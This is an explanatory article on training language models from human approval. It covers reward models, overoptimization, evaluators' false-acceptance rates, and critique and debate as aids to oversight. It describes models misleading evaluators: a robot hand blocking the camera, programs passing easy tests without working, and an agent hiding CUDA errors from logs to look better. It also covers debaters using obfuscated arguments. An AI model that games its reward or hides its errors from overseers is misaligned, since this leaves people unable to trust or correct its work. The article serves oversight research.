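# Training language models on human approval: errors that evaluators and their AI assistants miss

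## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but people can usually recognise a good result, such as summarising an article or writing a program that does what the customer meant. It became the most common way to turn a raw language model, which only predicts the next word of a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. But people sometimes judge wrongly, and a wrong answer that they approve earns the same reward as a right one. Since the method's first years, researchers have worried that training might therefore produce more wrong answers that people approve, and have proposed AI tools to help people judge better.

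### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. Most of what people want from a language model can't be scored automatically like this, and people are too slow to score every attempt, because the algorithms need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by adding a second network. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. The second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human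 preferences* (2017), teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 such judgements and under an hour of one person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a method that set the pattern for language models. The team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then evaluated outputs, ranking between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. In the final stage, the policy (the model in training) answered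 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human ratings, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to earn higher scores.

The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it makes the probability that people prefer output A to output B depend only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

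P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the evaluators' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if evaluators reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and training doesn't count this as an error. Reward models predict evaluators' choices fairly well. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose choices were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

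PPO usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible outputs. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd outputs unlike any the evaluators compared, and the reward model's scores for such outputs are unreliable. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, including any mistakes in them.

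### Best-of-n selection

Developers can apply the same kind of pressure without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the output with the highest score. A larger n makes it more likely that the search finds outputs the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates.

Varying n in best-of-n sampling is a convenient way to control optimization pressure, which is how far training or selection has moved the policy towards higher reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a simple formula for the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The divergence is about 1.8 for the best of 16, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning with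 PPO produces far more divergence for a similar gain in reward, so the same KL value represents different amounts of optimization pressure for the two methods.

The two methods also differ in which reward models work best. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for best-of-n, no reward model can beat one that ranks every output correctly. In RLHF, however, such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. Best-of-n results are therefore evidence about RLHF, but they cannot fully replace results from RLHF.

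### Correctness, verdict and reward

An early example of how this can go wrong comes from OpenAI, where evaluators watched through a camera as a robot tried to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward accurately reflected their judgment, but their judgment was wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person accepts it, and what reward it earns in training. The paper does this for two tasks. One is programming, with problems from the APPS collection. The other is reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). For each question, the policy must choose between two answers and argue for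 its choice.

| | A program (APPS) | A reading question (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The full test suite, on average 34 tests; the program must pass them all | The answer chosen by a group of three to five readers with no time limit |
| Human verdict | A student programmer with ten minutes, who can run the code and write tests | An experienced reader with three minutes, the passage and the policy's argument |
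| Training reward | Pass or fail on the two easiest tests in the suite | The score from a reward model that imitates human judgements |

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers built a reward that checks programs in roughly that way. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on the verdicts of people who had judged answers together with arguments, and the other on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of two models.

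Correctness can't be established with certainty, since a program can pass 34 tests and fail the 35th. Experimenters instead use a gold label, the best verdict they can get. Gold labels are too expensive to produce for every output in a large training run, so cheaper measures are used in their place.

When the reward model's scores differ from human judgments, the policy earns high scores for outputs that people would immediately reject. People will notice this, and new ratings can correct the reward model. Errors in the human judgments themselves are harder to fix, because new ratings from the same evaluators repeat them.

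### Counting the errors that get through

The false-acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. The accepted-error share is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. It equals the policy's error rate multiplied by the false-acceptance rate, so it can fall while the false-acceptance rate rises.

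Suppose an evaluator checks 100 outputs before training, of which 60 are wrong, and accepts 18 of the wrong ones. The false-acceptance rate is 30%, and the accepted-error share is 18%. After training, only 30 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the evaluator accepts 15 of them. The false-acceptance rate has risen to 50%, even though accepted errors have fallen from 18 to 15. The rate rose because caught errors fell by almost two thirds, from 42 to 15, while missed errors fell by only a sixth. Someone who uses whatever the evaluator approves is slightly better off, but someone who relies on the evaluator to stop errors should be worried, because half of them now get through. With the error rate cut in half, the false-acceptance rate would have had to exceed 60% for accepted errors to increase.

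A developer without gold labels sees none of this, and approval can rise whether or not the policy improves. If the evaluator rejects a tenth of the correct outputs both before and after training, approval rises from 54 outputs in 100 to 78, mostly because the policy has improved. But approval would also rise, from 54 to 66, if the policy still got 60 outputs wrong and the evaluator accepted 30 of those instead of 18.

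The false-acceptance rate can also rise without any particular answer becoming more misleading. For example, the 30 outputs that are still wrong after training may answer the hardest questions, and the evaluator may have accepted 15 of the 30 wrong answers to those questions before training too. The rate on those questions would then have been 50% both before and after, and training would only have removed errors that were easier to catch. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

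The false-rejection rate matters because an evaluator can get a false-acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything, which is useless. Even a small change in strictness moves the two rates in opposite directions, so anyone who claims that a tool helps evaluators has to show that it does more than make them stricter.

### Helping the evaluator

OpenAI addressed the robot hand problem by drawing thick white lines into the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. Evaluators need more elaborate help to judge programs and long texts, and most proposals use another AI model to provide it.

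Critique assistance is the simplest form of AI assistance. A model called a critic writes comments on the output's flaws, and the evaluator reads them before giving a verdict. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the policy's summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critic comments that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The evaluator can quickly check this against the story, but might never have thought of it alone. The scheme relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Saunders and colleagues trained one model as both policy and critic because they expected that any information the model had about its mistakes when writing would also be available to it when critiquing.

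In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it, so the evaluator hears only from the side that benefits from approval. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline to compare debate against, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). An ordinary chatbot also acts as a consultant when it answers a question and then explains why the answer is right, as does a policy that picks an answer to a reading question and defends it.

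Debate adds a second model that argues against the first. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides who won. One model's gain is the other's loss. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The evaluator can settle that last point even if they had not thought of passports themselves. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments must decide where this holds. Later versions change some of the rules. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, assigned each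 debater an answer to defend and gave the evaluators only limited access to the text the questions were about. In many experiments, an AI model judges the debate instead of a person.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called recursive reward modeling. People first train a model with ordinary human feedback on a task they can judge unaided. That model then helps them evaluate a second model on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. The paper's example is a model that writes fantasy novels. No evaluator can read a whole novel for every reward, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. People train these assistants in the same way. Each assistant's job has to be easier and narrower than the job it helps to evaluate. Together, the assistants also have to cover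 everything that matters, because the feedback doesn't constrain any aspect of the next model's work that nobody checks. The paper left open whether small mistakes by one model lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether the process can reduce them.

Finding flaws in a fixed set of answers is an easier test for a critic than helping an evaluator during training. When developers reward the policy for satisfying an evaluator who uses a critic, training rewards the errors that both of them miss. Studies therefore need to measure whether assistance still lowers the false-acceptance rate after developers have optimized the policy against the assisted evaluator, and how that result changes as the policy and the critic become more capable.

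## Why training on approval can favour errors that evaluators miss

Training on approval makes the outputs that evaluators like more common. Correct answers usually become more frequent, and obvious mistakes nearly disappear. The effect on wrong answers that look right is somewhere in between, and a formula for an idealized version of training gives their share of outputs.

### The optimum of reward with a penalty

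Suppose a developer maximizes the policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is one possible output for a given prompt, r(y) is its reward, and its old probability is the chance that the starting policy writes it. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Z is the sum of old probability × exp(r/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With a large β the policy barely changes, and with a very small β it produces almost only the outputs with the highest reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this optimum as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty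 (its β is 1 divided by the β here).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. So r(y) − β log(new probability/old probability) must be the same for every output, and solving for the new probability gives the formula.

The difference between two outputs' rewards determines how much their relative frequency changes. If one output scores 0.6 more than another and β is 0.2, its frequency relative to the other is multiplied by e³, or about 20. Correctness affects this only through the reward. An output that the starting policy never writes still has zero probability after training, however well it would score.

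### An example with four kinds of output

Suppose the reward is the probability that an evaluator approves the output, and β is 0.2. Before training, 30% of the policy's outputs are correct, 40% contain visible errors, 25% contain errors that only a critic reveals, and 5% contain errors that both the evaluator and the critic tend to miss. Without a critic, the evaluator approves 90% of correct outputs, 10% of outputs with visible errors, and 70% of outputs with either of the other two kinds of error. With a critic's help, the evaluator approves only 20% of outputs with errors that the critic can reveal, and the other approval rates stay the same.

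| Kind of output | Share before training | Approval without help | Share after training without help | Approval with help | Share after training with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 0.9 | 71.8% | 0.9 | 90.0% |
| Visible errors | 40% | 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Errors only a critic reveals | 25% | 0.7 | 22.0% | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| Errors both miss | 5% | 0.7 | 4.4% | 0.7 | 5.5% |

Before training, the evaluator without help accepts 25 of every 70 errors, a false-acceptance rate of 36%. Training raises this rate to 66%, because most of the remaining errors are convincing. With help, the rate rises from 18% to 45%. But the model makes far fewer errors after training, so accepted errors fall from 25% to 19% of all outputs without help, and from 12.5% to 4.5% with it.

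Whether the critic looks more or less useful after training depends on the measure. Before training, it halves both accepted errors as a share of all outputs and the false-acceptance rate. After training, it cuts the first by three quarters but the second by less than a third. If a developer instead trained without the critic and used it only for the final check, the false-acceptance rate would be 27% rather than 45%, but 7.7% of all outputs would be accepted errors rather than 4.5%. Training with the critic removes most of the errors it can reveal, so the remaining errors are mainly ones it misses.

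The false-acceptance rate would rise with other numbers too. If the reward is the evaluator's probability of approval, the rate on any single question goes up as β goes down, unless the evaluator is equally likely to accept every wrong answer to it. The derivative of the rate with respect to 1/β is the variance of the approval probability among the wrong answers. A higher rate after training is therefore to be expected, even if training makes the policy much better.

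Accepted errors are less predictable. With a weak penalty, they fall because correct answers have the highest approval and replace the other answers. With a strong penalty (β = 1), they rise slightly when evaluators have no help, from 25% to 26%, because convincing errors at first gain more as obvious errors disappear than they lose to correct answers.

The fall also depends on the policy being able to find correct answers. If a question is so hard that the starting policy never answers it correctly, and the three kinds of error start in the same proportions as before, every output is wrong and the accepted-error share equals the false-acceptance rate. It rises from 36% to 66% without help and from 18% to 45% with help. On questions like this, training on approval can only replace errors that people catch with errors that they miss.

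The example is simplified in several ways. It assumes the same mix of outputs for every question, whereas a real policy answers some questions almost always right and others almost always wrong. It also gives every error of one kind the same chance of approval, although training could favour the most persuasive errors within each kind. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a neural network can pick up skills or habits of argument that it rarely showed before, which may help it to be right or to seem right. The critic in the example never causes a false rejection. If its unfounded complaints lowered approval of correct outputs from 90% to 80%, accepted errors after training would be 7.0% of outputs instead of 4.5%, even with the same false-acceptance rate. Finally, the example uses the evaluator's approval itself as the reward, whereas in practice the reward comes from a model trained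 to predict that approval.

### When the reward model departs from the evaluators

The classic measurement of what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect imitation of human judgement dates from 2022 and the GPT-3 generation of models. Gao and colleagues wanted to optimize a policy against a reward model and track what people would think of the results, but this would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, compared pairs of outputs and always labelled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

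The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues called the fall overoptimization. Two curves fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are:

- best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that climb. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more gently, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. That curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues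 chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimize more, though the comparison covered only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, at least with the settings tested.

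Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the proxy was trained on, it may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length where they stop being better. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise that happens to be high. The gold score still rises in that case, only more slowly than the proxy score.

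Since 2022, others have repeated the design with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose linearly with the square root of log M. This growth is very slow, since the 500-fold increase in M raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The result held for best-of-n and for a simulation of the exponential formula above, and roughly held when a third of the labels were flipped at random. For the smallest proxy, though, log M itself fitted about as well. They trained no policies and had no human participants.

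Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train policies, using creative writing as the task. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and wrote a verdict, some after reasoning at length and others at once. The gold standard was a larger language model that the team had trained on Reddit votes for stories. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached higher gold ratings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 on a chess-style Elo scale and had dropped to 501 by the end of the run, so the rise and fall can still happen with current methods. A weak penalty doesn't fully explain this pattern, because in a separate comparison the weakest penalty gave the highest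 gold ratings, with a peak of 1,122 against 357 for the strongest.

A high gold rating didn't guarantee good writing, either. In one successful run, 94% of the sampled stories from the highest-rated point opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different language model compare stories from the two kinds of run. In 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split, it preferred the story from the run with judges that answered at once.

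All three studies concern the gap between a reward model and whoever supplies its labels. Convincing errors involve a different gap, between the labels and the truth. Gao and colleagues said that overoptimization can also arise when evaluators choose outputs that only appear to match what they want, and that their set-up didn't capture this. The two gaps can even have opposite effects. When a gold score that stands for human opinion falls, people like the outputs less, so they may well accept fewer of the errors.

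### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Another line of theory assumes that the reward model imitates the evaluators perfectly and attributes the errors to the limits of what evaluators can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI agent that acts in an environment, such as a computer, while evaluators see only some of the events, such as those recorded in a log file. The evaluators infer what probably happened and prefer the log whose likely events they value more. Standard RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the evaluators see, it therefore learns to reward events for how good they look to the evaluators, and the policy that earns the most reward is the one that looks best to them.

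Lang and colleagues describe the evaluators' mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluators' estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when there is no error in that direction, and both are averaged over everything the policy does. They use these quantities to define two failures, neither of which requires the policy to intend anything. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if its overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the evaluators. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and its true value are both lower, which means that it has given up too much true value to prove its good work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on what they did last week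 and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a policy that looks best with a policy that is best, in cases where neither is optimal by the other's standard. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The policy that looks best appears better than the policy that is best but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.

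In one worked example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent has added code to the command to discard error messages. The evaluators read the log. If it shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5.

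Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluators think that half of the logs with no message about CUDA hide a failure. They then value such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. An agent that hides its errors scores 11 when it succeeds and −5 when it fails, so its actual average is 3. The evaluators value each hidden failure at −2 instead of −5, so they think the agent averages 4.5. The table gives the same calculation for each strategy, and for a second case in which CUDA rarely installs and the evaluators are very suspicious.

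| Strategy | 50% success, 50% suspicion: true value | 50% success, 50% suspicion: apparent value | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true value | 10% success, 90% suspicion: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the case with 50% success, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because that looks best to the evaluators, even though logging them is best. This is called deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation error is 1.5 points. The incentive would disappear only if the evaluators believed that a silent log hides a failure more than five times in six. But suspicion can cause a different problem, called overjustification. In the case with 10% success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluators would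 mistake the resulting log for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to try CUDA and log the likely failure, which is worse but doesn't look suspicious.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm a correct model of the evaluators' beliefs. In the 10% case, the agent then stopped after installing the drivers, as it should, though they attributed this to luck. In the 50% case, it kept hiding errors. The log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent was set to discard error messages, so the evaluators' choices carry no information about how they value success under each setting separately.

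The theory depends heavily on evaluators not knowing how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues show that evaluators who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average value correctly, even from poor logs. Real evaluators can't do this, but they can learn from experience that a model hides errors. The theory leaves out this learning because it holds their beliefs fixed.

The theorem compares the trained policy with the truly best policy, not with the starting one. If outputs are either right or wrong and evaluators are sure of their verdicts, the average overestimation error is the accepted-error share. That share fell during training in the four-category example, which is compatible with the theorem because training can reduce accepted errors and still leave more of them than the best policy would. So the theorem doesn't predict that RLHF will make evaluators accept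 more errors than they did before training.

### What the general argument assumes

To get from this theory to a prediction about real language models, one has to assume the following:

1. Evaluators accept some wrong outputs more readily than others.
2. The policy can produce the wrong outputs that they accept readily, because it already does so sometimes or because it can learn to.
3. The training reward is higher for such errors, and the errors that earn a high reward in training also fool people.
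4. Training moves the policy far enough for the change to show.

If these assumptions hold, the exponential formula implies a higher false-acceptance rate on a given question. For accepted errors to become more common as well, we must also assume that correct answers gain too little to offset the higher rate. The conclusions follow mathematically from the assumptions, but every assumption is empirical, and each could hold on one task and fail on another.

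Evaluators are unlikely to be equally good at spotting every error, so the first assumption is fairly safe. I expect the third to fail most often. Developers optimize a reward model or a few automatic tests, and an error that exploits a quirk of either may be obvious to a person. For example, a program might pass two easy tests by printing the expected answers, and anyone who read the code would notice. Overoptimization curves can't show whether the third assumption holds, because a gold model, not a person, judged the outputs in those experiments. Testing it requires having people judge a trained policy's outputs and comparing their judgments with gold labels, as Wen and colleagues did.

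How much training favours correct answers depends largely on how hard the task is for the policy. Training on questions it can nearly solve should mostly produce more correct answers, but when questions are too hard for it to learn to solve, it can gain approval only by becoming more convincing.

With a critic, the argument depends on one more empirical assumption, that some errors get past both the critic and the evaluator and that the policy can produce them. In the example, these errors made up 5% of the starting outputs and caused nearly all of the rise in the false-acceptance rate with help. If they made up only 1%, and the other 4% were errors that the critic reveals, that rate would rise from 15% to 26% instead of from 18% to 45%. If there were none, it would hardly change.

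## Arguments about whether critiques can keep up

The number of errors that both the evaluator and the critic miss depends on what critics can find and how people use the critics' comments. Suppose a policy writes a program that should return the largest total of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list. The program stores the best total so far, starting at 0. The line that sets this starting value is wrong but looks harmless, and the program works on almost any list a person would think to try. A critic comments that the program returns 0 for the list −3, −1, −2, where the right answer is −1. The evaluator can run the program on that list and see the mistake in seconds, without understanding the rest of the code.

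The case for critiques generalises from examples like this. It assumes that people can check a stated flaw more easily than they can find it, that a critic as capable as the policy can find the policy's flaws, that the critic will report them, and that the evaluator will act correctly on the report. If all of this holds, evaluators may be able to keep up as AI improves, because the critic will improve along with the policy.

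### Where checking is easier than finding

Saunders and colleagues compare critiques to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. In one of their test tasks, a model must set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a setting that works can be very hard, but a critic can show that a proposed one is wrong by naming one clause that fails.

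Critiques only make it easier to show that an output is wrong. For example, a single input can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it is bug-free. An evaluator who sees no valid critique still has to decide how much that means, which depends on how good the critic is.

For some questions, checking a critique may be no easier than judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, where a critique of a proposed answer may raise a complex economic question that may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Even when the answers were summaries, their contractors agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. This is weak evidence that critiques are no easier to check, since two people can agree that both flaws are real but disagree about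 which critique is more helpful.

### Flaws that a critic misses or cannot explain

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may recognise flaws in its own output because recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. This is plausible for slips, which a second look at the finished output may reveal, but a second look doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If a model has learned that a library function sorts from low to high when it actually sorts from high to low, it will misuse the function when writing code and overlook the error when critiquing it. A critic built from a different model helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

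A critic may also detect that something is wrong without being able to say what. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the other used the severity of the flaws in its critiques, as judged by people. For summaries and the true-or-false formulas, choosing by the model's estimates gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, so the critiques left out something useful. For addition and reading questions, the critiques did better. The gap for summaries was about the same at every model size. It may exist because a model can recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor, and so predict a flaw without having found one.

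Training can also affect which flaws a critic reports. If developers reward it for comments that people rate as helpful, the critic is itself trained on human approval. It may then learn to favor flaws that sound convincing over important flaws that are hard to explain.

### What evaluators do with critiques

Some critiques are false, and evaluators have to recognise them. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good output may look just like a good critique of a poor one. False critiques also make up a larger share of critiques as the policy improves. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. If half of 100 outputs are wrong, it makes 55 objections, of which 10 are false. If only 10 outputs are wrong, it makes 27 objections, of which 18 are false. Evaluators who check every objection then spend most of their checking time on correct outputs.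 If they stop checking, they will either reject good work or ignore the critic.

A valid critique only helps if it changes the evaluator's mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounted for what judges believed before a debate, which separates real corrections from answers they already knew. People corrected their judgments but weaker AI models did not, so experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much assistance helps people. Judges who started out less confident gained more from debate, which is a concern because evaluators are likely to accept convincing errors with confidence.

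Critiques should be most useful when they direct the evaluator to evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the wrong human verdicts in earlier consultancy experiments occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A critic can counter this by quoting the passage the consultant left out.

### Obfuscated arguments

In some wrong arguments, a critic cannot identify the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges.

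Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. If a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. The debater notes that any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor.

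Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but they can't tell which without finding the factor. The honest debater can only guess a range, and the opponent then divides that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that the debate is still on the branch with the error is one in a million. Otherwise, the evaluator ends up checking a true claim.

The evaluator also can't simply distrust such arguments, because a dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. Checking individual steps rarely distinguishes the two, since almost every step in the unsound argument is right too. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime-number argument would make a real debate fail, because the honest debater could explain why the quick test is easier to trust than a search for factors. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build arguments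 without this weakness for every physics question they studied.

They also give a general recipe, in which the debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Each subclaim must be strong enough that, if it is false and people accept it anyway, it supports the wrong answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has probably collected several false subclaims that help their case, but doesn't know which ones are false, and neither does an opponent with the same knowledge.

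Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only when checking steps at random would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The argument must be either short or so robust that only many separate flaws could make its conclusion wrong. The same limit applies to a critic reading a long research report. It doesn't apply to the program with the failing input, because the critic could test the whole program without locating the faulty line.

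Asking the model instead to write out its complete reasoning in steps that people can check is not always practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written reasoning can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for defeating a bad argument without anyone having to find its flaw. One model, the prover, answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, gaining or losing in proportion to the estimator's error. The prover divides that subclaim further, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

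In the prime-number argument, the estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one range, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it averages zero. It can average more than zero only if it has information about where the factor is.

The drawback is that an estimator can also use this tactic against a sound argument. Suppose a proof needs all of its 100 steps, and all of them are correct. The estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong, which would make the proof fail, and give each step a 99% chance of being right. Each of these probabilities is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains little from betting against any of them.

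Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Their proof uses a ρ of 100. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The claim becomes false only if at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, turn out to be flawed, so ρ is 4.

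The main theorem guarantees that, with d rounds of debate, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. It also guarantees that for every prover, some estimator with not too much more computing power limits the prover's average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This limit on dishonest provers doesn't require stability. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when its conclusion is true, so instability adds false rejections but not false acceptances.

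The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the estimator it describes. The proof constructs one using the true answers, which developers don't have, and the limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee also holds on average over questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong, and it assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

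*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to every individual question. In its protocol, the prover must also say which subclaims are true, and it loses if its argument is too unstable. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the prover claims that two thirds of studies support the drug when most do not. At least a quarter of the studies it says support the drug don't, so picking one of them at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie.

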